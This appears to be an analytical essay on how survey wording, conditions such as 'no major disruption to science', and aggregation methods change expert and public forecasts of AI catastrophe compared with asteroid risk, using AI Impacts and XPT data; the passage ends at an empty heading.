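Imagine 100 possible futures. In 50 of them, AI progress is fast enough to produce HLMI by 2047 unless a war stops it, and in the other 50 it's too slow. War breaks out in 20 of the fast futures but only 5 of the slow ones. We can now calculate three different probabilities of HLMI by 2047:

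- If we imagine away all the wars, HLMI arrives in 50 of the 100 futures, or 50%.
- If we look only at the 75 futures that happen to be peaceful, HLMI arrives in 30 of them, or 40%.
- If we count every future, HLMI arrives in 30 of the 100, or 30%.

The 40% is the true conditional probability, and multiplying it by the 75% chance of peace gives the correct answer, 30%. But someone who reads "assume that human scientific activity continues" may well imagine the same futures with the wars removed and answer 50%. Multiplying that by 75% gives 37.5%, which is too high. The two readings give the same answer only if progress in AI doesn't affect the chance of a disruption, which seems unlikely for war and very unlikely for regulation.

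A natural base rate covers all futures, including those with wars and depressions, while a no-disruption forecast covers only those without major disruption to science. In those futures, the chance that an asteroid wrecks civilisation before HLMI arrives is zero by assumption. The ratio of the two numbers therefore doesn't measure how much more likely an AI catastrophe is than an asteroid catastrophe in any single set of futures.

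Assuming no major disruption to science makes little difference to the comparison with asteroids. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that HLMI, if it exists, has an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 gives 2.5%. Ord's estimate for extinction by asteroid is about 1 in 4 million over the same 24 years, so the HLMI figure is about 100,000 times as large. This is only an illustration, because the bad outcome could come long after 2047. If there were a 30% chance of a disruption that would rule out HLMI, the 2.5% would fall to 1.75%, which is still about 70,000 times the asteroid figure.

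The correction matters much more when the other danger is itself a likely disruption, as in LeCun's newer comparison of AI with a nuclear holocaust. Suppose someone gives nuclear war a 30% chance this century and an AI catastrophe a 35% chance if no such war happens first. If the war would prevent the AI catastrophe, the unconditional chance of an AI catastrophe is 35% × 70%, or 24.5%, so nuclear war is more likely even though 35% is higher than 30%.

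### What counts as a disruption?

One respondent might count COVID-19 as a major negative disruption to science because it closed laboratories and universities around the world, while another might not, because AI research continued. Whether such events count makes a large difference to *d*, because Madhav and colleagues' estimate of a 2% to 3% yearly chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 comes to between 38% and 51% over 24 years.

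However, it makes little difference to the probability of HLMI. If another such pandemic would barely slow AI down, P(A | D) is also close to 50%, and so is the unconditional probability. But someone who mixes the two definitions, taking a *d* of 45% from mild pandemics and then assuming that a disruption rules out HLMI, would wrongly cut the 50% to about 27%.

Regulation is a harder case because it could be both likely and effective. An international ban on training more powerful AI would not stop chemistry, medicine or astronomy, so "human scientific activity" would continue, and someone who wanted the ban might not call it "negative". Read literally, then, the condition still leaves room for a ban, and respondents should allow for one when they give their date. But a respondent could also take the condition to mean that research goes on as usual, and leave bans out. If regulation has a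 30% chance of derailing AI, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate, a 50% forecast that leaves bans out is equivalent to a 35% forecast that allows for them.

The 2011 wording was clearer about bans, because a ban is obviously not a global catastrophe. AI Impacts tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a law against using HLMI shouldn't affect their answers, but a law against developing it still could.

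The condition is most awkward when AI itself causes the disruption. Suppose that in 2035 an AI well short of HLMI helps somebody make a virus that kills a billion people, and research collapses. The condition excludes this event as a major disruption, even though it is an AI catastrophe that a comparison with natural disasters is supposed to count. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of AI Impacts' post about the survey objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed HLMI. If so, estimating the danger by multiplying the chance of HLMI by the chance of disaster after HLMI leaves out every disaster that comes before HLMI.

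Unlike a war, a disruption caused by AI can raise the corrected figure for AI risk, even though it lowers the chance of HLMI. To correct for both effects, we would multiply the forecast of HLMI by 1 − *d* and then add the chance of a catastrophe from weaker AI.

### Does the condition explain a gap of 69 years?

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI. The two ought to come at about the same time, since a job consists of tasks and HLMI can do all of them.

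*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a similar gap for 2016, and the gap was larger in 2022.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Only the HLMI question included the assumption of no major disruption to science. People who answered the full automation question could account for wars and collapses, so perhaps they gave later dates because they expected such disruptions. We can calculate how much disruption they would have had to expect to explain the later dates.

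Adamczewski reports the average answers from the half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years. If a disruption rules out the milestone, the average for full automation should equal the average for HLMI multiplied by 1 − *d*. The last row of the table uses the combined forecasts instead. In Adamczewski's version of the original method, these reach 80% for HLMI and 50% for full automation in 2110.

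| By when | HLMI | Full automation | *d* needed to explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years after the survey | 18.3% | 6.0% | 67% |
| 20 years after the survey | 34.7% | 12.3% | 65% |
| 2110 | 80% | 50% | 38% |

A two-thirds chance of a disruption within ten years means a rate of about 11% a year. At that rate, the chance over 20 years would be about 89%, but the *d* we need hardly changes between 10 and 20 years, and then it falls. The chance that a disruption has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. The explanation would hold only if respondents thought a disaster was likely before 2033, expected almost no further danger in the next ten years, and expected a partial recovery by 2110.

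If a disruption makes the milestone less likely but not impossible, *d* has to be even higher. Suppose HLMI is a quarter as likely in a disrupted world as in an undisrupted one. The 10-year answers then require a *d* of 67% divided by 0.75, or 89%. If HLMI is more than a third as likely, even a *d* of 100% wouldn't be enough.

The same respondents' other answers are also hard to reconcile with such a gloomy view. Before the question about full automation, they estimated when machines would be able to do four particular jobs, again without the no-disruption assumption. Adamczewski's figures for one of these jobs, retail salesperson, show a median probability of 90% by 2073. More than a quarter of respondents gave 100%, which leaves no room for a disruption that prevents it. The median for full automation over the same 50 years was only 10%. A disruption could come after machines can do retail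 sales but before they can do the hardest jobs, so these answers don't rule the explanation out. But they suggest that many people ignore disruption even without being told to.

The condition might still explain part of the gap. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a little under a 20% chance of full automation by then, a difference of just over 30 percentage points. A *d* of 10% would account for 5 of those points, and a *d* of 30% for 15. If respondents shared Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' view of war and regulation, the condition could explain nearly all of the gap, but only over about 20 years, not 10.

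Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and they mention the difference in conditions as only one possibility. Another is that respondents first considered four specific jobs (retail salesperson, truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher) and had to name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine performing surgery may be more cautious than someone who has pictured "every task" in the abstract. Respondents may also have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't, or answered about when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

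I think the list of jobs is more likely to be the main cause, because it could produce a large gap at every date even if nobody expected an imminent disaster. But nobody has separated these explanations. Adamczewski recommends merging both sets of answers into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Merging may be a sensible way to average out a quirk of wording, but only part of the merged forecast is conditional on no disruption, so we can't correct it with a single *d*.

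### How to test it

The closest thing to a test so far is an unplanned comparison in a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). Forty-nine people from the 2016 survey again answered the original question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which assumed no major disruption to science. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2076. A separate group of 289 researchers answered a question without that assumption, and their date for a 50% chance was 2060.

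Removing the condition should, by itself, have made the date later, but the date was 16 years earlier. The larger group's definition was also easier to meet, since machines had to beat only the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The smaller group was unusual too, having given a date of 2062 three years before. We therefore can't determine the effect of the condition from this result, though it suggests that other changes in wording can easily outweigh that effect.

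To isolate the condition's effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same definition of HLMI and randomly choose who sees the condition. They could also randomise whether people first consider particular jobs, which would test the other leading explanation. With four groups, they could measure each effect separately and whether one changes the other. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment of this kind.

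Detecting a small effect would take a lot of people. In the 2023 survey, the average probability given for HLMI within 20 years was 34.7%, but answers varied widely: 15% of people said 4% or less, and 15% said 75% or more. If the chance of a disruption, *d*, is 30% and a disruption rules out HLMI, removing the condition should lower the average by about 10 points. About 170 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If *d* is 10%, the drop is only 3.5 points, and each group would need more than 1,500 people. The whole 2023 survey collected 1,714 answers about HLMI.

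An easier first step would be to read what respondents have already written. AI Impacts (2022) invited them to explain how they had interpreted the question about full automation and which considerations had mattered to them. If they gave late dates because they expected disruption, their comments should often mention war and collapse.

### The case for keeping the condition

It makes sense to tell AI researchers to ignore disasters, because they know how hard it is to build better AI but have no special knowledge of whether China will invade Taiwan. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI. If respondents had to account for disasters, a date of 2080 could come from someone who thinks the technology is difficult or from someone who thinks it's easy but expects a war. Telling them to assume no major disruption should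 make their answers mostly reflect the technical difficulty.

The conditional answer is also the right one for some decisions. A government planning how to retrain workers after HLMI can ignore futures in which a war has destroyed the data centres, because it won't need the plan then. If researchers dropped the condition now, they also couldn't tell whether a change in the forecast came from new opinions about AI or from the new wording.

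Researchers could follow the conditional question with two more, one asking for the chance of a disruption and one asking for the probability of HLMI across all futures, including those with a disruption. They would have to define a disruption, for example as a fall of at least half in worldwide spending on AI research that lasts at least two years. They could then ask about natural disasters, war, economic collapse, deliberate restrictions and harm from AI separately, so that readers can include or exclude each cause. People who study war or economics might give better estimates of those causes than AI researchers would.

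Asking for all three numbers also provides a check on the answers. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance without a disruption and puts *d* at 20%. The futures without a disruption contribute 40 percentage points to the unconditional answer. An unconditional answer of 42% therefore implies a 10% chance of HLMI after a disruption, which is reasonable. An answer of 55% implies a 75% chance, so the respondent either believes that disruption speeds up AI or has misunderstood one of the questions. An answer of 30% would contradict the other two, because it implies a chance below zero.

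## What do other built-in assumptions change?

The no-disruption assumption affects forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. The most quoted figure for the danger of HLMI, a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, depends instead on the assumption that HLMI "will at some point exist". Other forecasts assume that AGI arrives by a certain date, that nobody restrains the AI companies, or that no other disaster comes first. Each of these assumptions can change the comparison with a natural hazard, sometimes more than the no-disruption assumption does.

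### Assuming that HLMI exists

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about 2,700 AI researchers how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity "in the long run". Each researcher divided 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

Researchers had to suppose that somebody had built HLMI, even if they doubted that anyone ever would. To remove this assumption, we would multiply each person's answer by the chance they give HLMI of ever existing, then add the risk from weaker AI. Before that addition, an answer of 5% becomes 4.75% for someone who is 95% sure that HLMI will exist and 1% for someone who gives it a 20% chance. The survey asked when HLMI would arrive but not whether it ever would, so we can't make this correction for the whole group.

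Writers who cite the result can at least include the condition, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does when it reports that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

The missing end date is a bigger problem for a comparison with asteroids. At Ord's estimated rate of one in 100 million a year, an asteroid has a 5% chance of killing everyone within about 5 million years, and a 63% chance within 100 million, if nothing else kills us first. So an undated 5% for AI is far higher than the asteroid risk over the next century but far lower than the risk over the next 100 million years.

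### Three questions about extinction

Each researcher also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and none assumed that HLMI would exist.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
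| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The version with a deadline comes closest to being comparable with a hazard rate. Its median of 5% in 100 years works out to an average of about 1 in 1,950 a year.

The outcome includes disempowerment, so Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for an existential catastrophe from natural causes is a better match than his figure for extinction by asteroid. The 5% median is 500 times as high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the 14.4% mean as "extinction risk", which leaves out disempowerment. That mean is also nearly three times the median.

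AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey points out that if the risk is 5% within 100 years, it must be at least 5% for all time. But a 5% risk for all time could be almost entirely in later centuries, so it means only that the risk for this century is at most 5%.

The researchers' answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Adding a one-century deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance in samples of this size. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger within that century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

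The mean risk estimate was 9% when the question assumed that HLMI exists and 16.2% when it didn't. That assumption should raise the estimate, unless much of the danger comes from weaker AI. Something else about the questions must therefore have mattered more, possibly the requirement to divide 100% between good and bad outcomes. So we can't measure the assumption's effect by subtracting one mean from the other.

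### Extinction if AGI arrives by 2070

In a survey after the tournament, the XPT's organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world by AI. A second version of the question assumed transformative AI (TAI) instead, defined as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year.

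Hadshar compares the answers to the later survey with the tournament forecasts of the same 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts. Their median tournament forecasts for extinction by AI differ from the full tournament's 0.38% and 3% because not everyone in the tournament took the survey.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
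| Extinction by 2100 if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100 if TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200 if TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast when they assume AGI. But the tournament asked whether AI would cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000, while the later survey asked only about "human extinction", without defining it or specifying a cause. Read literally, the later question also covers extinction from nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

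On that reading, the fair comparison is with the tournament's forecasts of extinction from any cause. Those were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the forecasts that assume AGI, so the assumption would have added nothing. The groups aren't identical, since the tournament's 6% includes experts on other subjects, and many people who had just been told to imagine AGI probably did answer about AI. But because of the wording, we can't tell whether the assumption raised the forecasts fourfold or not at all.

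### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

If the respondents did mean extinction by AI, we still need the chance of AGI by 2070 to make their conditional forecast unconditional. Hadshar reports median estimates of that chance from the same survey of 13% for superforecasters and 20% for AI experts.

For superforecasters, the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and humanity is extinct by 2100 is 13% × 1%, or 0.13%. This is lower than their direct forecast of 0.225% because it leaves out the other 87% of futures, in which AGI might still arrive in 2080 or a weaker AI might cause extinction. The two forecasts agree if the risk in those other futures is about 0.11%. For the experts, 20% × 6% is 1.2%, so the risk in the remaining futures would have to be 1% to reach their direct forecast of 2%, and neither that figure nor the superforecasters' 0.11% is absurd.

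Multiplying a conditional forecast by the probability of its condition leaves out more possible futures when the condition is less likely. Superforecasters gave TAI by 2070 only a 3.8% chance, so multiplying by their 1% conditional forecast gives 0.038%, about a sixth of their direct forecast. Treating 0.038% as the total risk from AI would ignore any risk in futures without TAI by 2070, which superforecasters considered over 96% likely.

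There is also a problem with multiplying medians. Here are three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | AGI by 2070 | Extinction if AGI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Ben | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Carla | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Median | 20% | 1% | 0.9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 0.2%, but the median of the forecasters' own products is 0.9%. If they kept their answers about AGI but rearranged their answers about extinction, so that Ana said 1%, Ben 0.1% and Carla 10%, both medians would stay the same but the median product would fall to 0.1%. Readers can't tell from published medians who gave which pair of answers, so researchers should multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

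The problem is worse when the two medians come from different questions. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later took the survey gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In the later survey, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, a lower probability for a date 20 years later. The questions defined AGI differently, and only about 30 superforecasters answered the one about Bostrom. Multiplying 21% by 1% gives 0.21%, which is close to the direct forecast of 0.225% only by coincidence.

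Conditional forecasts are still useful because we can update the chance of the condition without repeating the whole survey. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median superforecaster in LEAP gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date if that happens is 2047, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then (half of 80%). If the 1% risk of extinction still held, the futures with AGI would contribute at least 0.4%, about three times the 0.13% from the earlier survey. This update is rough because LEAP has its own definition of AGI and its own forecasters.

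### Who is expected to intervene?

A forecast of disaster depends on how hard the forecaster expects people to try to prevent it. Some XPT teams argued that governments would regulate AI successfully and that nobody would trust it with critical systems. Others expected regulation to fail and people to hand those systems to AI for the sake of efficiency.

A survey can also ask people to assume that most of that response won't happen. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. They took the question about "future AI advances" from the 2023 survey, which set no time limit, and added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

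Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median AI researcher in 2023 said 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the sentence they added may have raised the answers. They also mention that the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers.

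The sentence could explain the whole difference only if the audience thought outside intervention was very likely. If intervention would remove the danger completely, they would have to believe it was 90% likely for a 50% risk without intervention to become a 5% risk overall. If intervention would only reduce the danger, even certainty that it would happen might not be enough. The sentence therefore probably explains only part of the difference, and it can't explain the rise during the evening, because the audience saw the same wording both times.

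The same issue arises with asteroids. Long-run impact rates leave out deflection, because nobody could deflect an asteroid when the craters formed. But Samotsvety's estimate of a 0.02% chance that an asteroid kills more than a million people within ten years allows for deflection. Without deflection, the figure would be 0.04%.

Suppose that the group's 10% for an equally deadly AI disaster allows for regulation and other precautions, and that without them it would be 15%. The 15% is invented, but it lets us see what happens when the two sides don't match:

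| | Asteroid with deflection (0.02%) | Asteroid without deflection (0.04%) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI with precautions (10%)** | 500 times | 250 times |
| **AI without precautions (15%)** | 750 times | 375 times |

The ratio is 500 if we include prevention on both sides and 375 if we exclude it from both. If we include it on only one side, the ratio can be anywhere from 250 to 750, and our choice of side can make either danger look worse.

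Which matched comparison to use depends on the purpose. We should include prevention when predicting what will happen, but to decide whether prevention is worth paying for, we need the risk without it. In a comment on an essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Malcolm Sharpe points out that even if we were certain to divert any dangerous asteroid, a risk of about 0% would be no reason to stop preparing, because the risk would rise if we stopped.

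Sharpe doubts that AI has an equivalent figure. If we remove all human activity, there is no AI and no risk. If we remove only the safety work, we have to imagine companies making their systems more powerful without making them more controllable, even though customers want products that follow instructions. He argues that the figure is easier to define for climate change, because a company with no incentive to cut emissions has no reason to care about them.

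His conclusion that probabilities are useless for AI risk goes too far. There may be no natural baseline, but researchers can choose one, such as a world with no new AI laws after 2026 in which companies do whatever safety work is profitable. They could then ask the same forecasters for the risk in that world and in the same world with a particular law added. The difference would be an estimate of the law's effect on the risk, which is what a government needs to know. "Largely unimpeded" is too vague to be the baseline, because one forecaster may imagine today's laws and another no laws at all.

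### When one catastrophe prevents another

Forecasts of AI catastrophe also differ in whether they account for the chance that another disaster happens first. A reader's comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* contrasts the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 with an earlier Samotsvety forecast of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend. Samotsvety's question excluded futures in which a catastrophe happens before sufficiently advanced AI exists. This exclusion can't explain much of the gap, since an earlier catastrophe would need a 91% chance of happening to reduce 25% to 2.13%. The gap may owe more to the events being forecast, since Samotsvety's was a takeover and the superforecasters' was the death of a tenth of humanity.

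Clancy had to correct for competing risks in the opposite direction. He wanted to know how dangerous engineered pandemics would be in a world that still resembled ours, but the XPT's forecasts covered all futures, including ones where humanity is already extinct or AI has transformed the economy.

Clancy first estimated the chance of leaving the familiar world by 2100. He added the chance of extinction from something other than an engineered pandemic to the chance of TAI. This gave 3.65% for superforecasters (0.9% plus 2.75%) and 30.1% for experts (5.1% plus 25%). He then assumed that pandemics stop once the familiar world ends, and divided each pandemic forecast by the chance that the familiar world still existed.

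The table gives the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of people within five years.

| By when | Superforecasters, original | Superforecasters, adjusted | Experts, original | Experts, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.22% | 1.26% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 1.52% | 8% | 9.06% |
| 2100 | 4% | 4.16% | 10.25% | 14.62% |

The adjustment barely changes the forecasts of superforecasters, who thought a transformation unlikely. It raises the experts' forecast for the period to 2030 by 3% of its original value, and their forecast for the period to 2100 by 43%. The second increase is larger because a longer period leaves more time for something else to happen first.

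The experts' adjustment is probably too large, because a transformation can't prevent a pandemic that has already happened. If both events happen at constant rates, the adjusted forecast is about 12.1%, not 14.62%.

The 25% chance of TAI is also weakly supported. Among participants who took the later survey, only five AI experts had answered that question in the tournament. When 23 answered it in the later survey, their median was 5%, and using that figure would reduce Clancy's adjusted forecast to about 11.4%. Pandemics may also continue after a transformation, since powerful AI could make engineered ones easier to create as well as easier to prevent.

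This adjustment matters for the comparison with natural disasters because historical rates don't account for the possibility of AI transforming the world. The XPT's experts gave a severe natural pandemic an 8.1% chance by 2100, compared with 17.7% from the historical record. Clancy's method raises their forecast to about 11.6%, so competing risks explain at most a little over a third of the gap. They explain almost none of the gap for superforecasters, whose forecast rises only from 3.6% to about 3.8%.

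Competing risks hardly change the chance of extinction by asteroid this century. Even a 3% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 would reduce the already tiny asteroid risk by at most 3% of its value. Over millions of years, competing risks can matter more than the asteroid rate itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Ord's total risk of about one in six per century continued forever and that every such catastrophe meant extinction. Humanity would then last about 550 years on average, and the chance of an asteroid eventually causing our extinction would be about 1 in 180,000. With the same asteroid rate and no other dangers, extinction by asteroid would eventually be almost certain.

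## How much does the answer depend on how the question is asked?

When researchers asked members of the public about extinction a second time, this time asking for odds instead of a percentage and including a list of very rare events, the median answer fell by a factor of more than half a million. Switching to odds shouldn't change the answer, because 1% and 1 in 100 are the same number. Telling forecasters to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 should change their answers, because it changes what the question means.

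### Percentages and odds

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US. When the researchers asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. Both answers were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said this made him wonder whether the institute had learned anything by asking the specialists.

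The researchers then gave the same group a different form that listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Size of the fall |
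|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Some retellings give 1 in 30 million as the figure for extinction from any cause, but that is the figure for AI.

Under the new form of the question, the public's estimate of the risk from AI falls from above Ord's estimate for extinction by asteroid over the same period (1 in 1.3 million) to below it. The earlier answer of 2% is about 26,000 times Ord's figure, and the new answer of 1 in 30 million is about 23 times lower than his.

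The lower answers aren't necessarily correct. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from any cause would be about a twelfth of Ord's estimate for asteroids alone. The respondents probably weren't making a claim about asteroids. They may only have meant "very unlikely" and chosen smaller numbers because the new form offered them.

We can't tell whether the odds or the examples caused the fall, because the researchers introduced both at once. The respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. To separate the causes, the researchers would have to divide new respondents at random into four groups, which would answer in either percentages or odds, with or without the examples.

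Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about whether the rare examples or the use of odds mattered more. One expected the examples to have the larger effect. Another thought that odds alone would change people's answers, because people mostly see odds used for long shots such as lottery wins, and percentages for events like elections. A 0.1% chance of extinction feels low to this reader, but a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high.

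There is some evidence that both the examples people see and the format of the question affect their answers. Karger describes a later survey in which the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared an open-ended question about probabilities with a visual scale from 0% to 100%. Fewer people answered 0%, 50% or 100% with the scale, and the difference was largest among people who were less comfortable with numbers.

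### When the asteroid is one of the examples

If someone always picks the lowest number on the list, their forecast depends on which examples the researchers included. Suppose the lowest example is extinction by asteroid, at 1 in 1.3 million. This person gives AI the same probability, and a newspaper could report that they consider AI as dangerous as an asteroid. If the researchers add the chance that a newborn becomes president, at 1 in 10 million, the same person ranks AI well below the asteroid without having changed their mind about AI.

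People can also give a probability that they consider low but others consider high. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance that it causes extinction at around 15%.

Reference points might still help people tell small probabilities apart. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a plan to give forecasters a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and ask whether their estimate is higher or lower. But when the purpose is to compare AI with a natural hazard, showing forecasters the hazard's rate first is circular, because it may shift the forecast that we then divide by that rate.

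Researchers can keep a reference event, such as an asteroid impact, from influencing a forecast by asking for the forecast before mentioning the event. They could also show different groups different reference events and compare their forecasts. If people shown an asteroid impact put the risk from AI at 1 in 100,000 and people shown a car crash put it at 1%, the reference event is affecting their answers more than their beliefs about AI are.

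The XPT's participants also had reference points. Their background material on AI risk included seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. Karger remembers that when an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was just "one random philosopher's beliefs".

### Would the specialists have moved as much?

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the new form would have affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because many experts already had a view about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader agreed but said that "less" could still mean a thousandfold drop for superforecasters and a ten-thousandfold drop for experts.

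Even drops that large would leave AI about four times as likely as an asteroid to cause extinction on the experts' forecast, and five times as likely on the superforecasters'. A 600,000-fold drop, like the public's, would make the asteroid the more likely cause on both. AI therefore stays ahead if the specialists' answers shift much less than the public's, but not if they shift only slightly less.

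The evidence is indirect, because the institute hadn't yet tried the new form on either group of specialists when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024. The result from Bruine de Bruin and Carman supports the employee, since answer format mattered most to the less numerate. Research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, as described by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, also supports the employee. They found that rounding geopolitical forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate and discarded information, especially from the best forecasters. Jeffrey Friedman, one of Mellers' co-authors, said that precision helped especially with very rare events. Good forecasters' small distinctions therefore seem to be informative, at least for events common enough to score, but one-in-a-million events are too rare for that.

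The tournament itself gives weaker support. Between the first private forecasts and the end, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. These changes are tiny compared with the public's, but they show how the specialists responded to months of argument, and people who are hard to persuade could still be sensitive to a question's format.

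Superforecasters also gave AI a one in a million chance of causing extinction by 2030, so answering in percentages didn't stop them from using very small numbers. Their other forecasts could still depend on the answer format, though. The public's median for the same question was also very small, at 0.001% (1 in 100,000), yet the public's forecasts for 2100 fell sharply when the format changed.

### One group, three averages

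Superforecasters disagreed about AI far more than their median suggests. Their highest answer for extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer.

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted the answers from all the tournament's participants to yearly risks and analysed them. Seven of the 163 participants, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. The other answers, converted back to risks by 2100, range from 1 in 100 billion to 92%. A few extreme answers may have been careless, but the middle 90% of the nonzero answers still range from about 1 in a million to 37%.

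The bottom of that narrower range is just above Ord's estimate for an asteroid. At most about 15 of the 163 participants, including the seven who answered zero, gave extinction from AI a lower probability than Ord gave extinction from an asteroid. LeCun's view therefore had some support in the tournament, but from fewer than one in ten participants.

When answers are this far apart, the result depends heavily on how we combine them. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies all *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. Suppose five people put the chance that AI causes extinction in the next hundred years at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million, 1 in a billion and 1 in a trillion, and we compare their answers with Ord's estimate of 1 in a million for an asteroid.

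| Way of combining the five answers | Result for AI | Compared with asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.2% | about 2,000 times as likely |
| Median | 1 in a million | equally likely |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 4 million | a quarter as likely |

The same answers from the five people let us report that they consider a catastrophe from AI more likely than one from an asteroid, less likely, or equally likely.

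In the real tournament, AI stays ahead of natural causes other than disease whichever method we use, but the size of the lead varies. These are Grilo's yearly risks for the period to 2100, with zeros left out:

| Way of combining | AI | Natural causes other than disease | AI compared with natural causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 1.6 million | 200 times |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 2.1 million | 120 times |
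| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 830 | 1 in 12,000 | 14 times |

Someone who carelessly compared the arithmetic mean for natural causes with the geometric mean for AI would conclude that nature was 1.5 times as dangerous as AI.

Each method has a weakness. A few very high answers dominate the arithmetic mean, although it is a sensible choice for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to the difference between a billionth and a trillionth, which few people can judge. A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero. If we replace the seven zeros for AI with the lowest nonzero answer, the geometric mean falls from 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 43,000. Such low answers barely affect the median, but it also doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are.

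Counting how many participants gave AI a higher probability than natural causes would be a simpler way to rank the two risks than comparing averages. Most participants gave a probability for both, and the count would not depend on how small those probabilities were.

### How to test a one-in-a-million forecast

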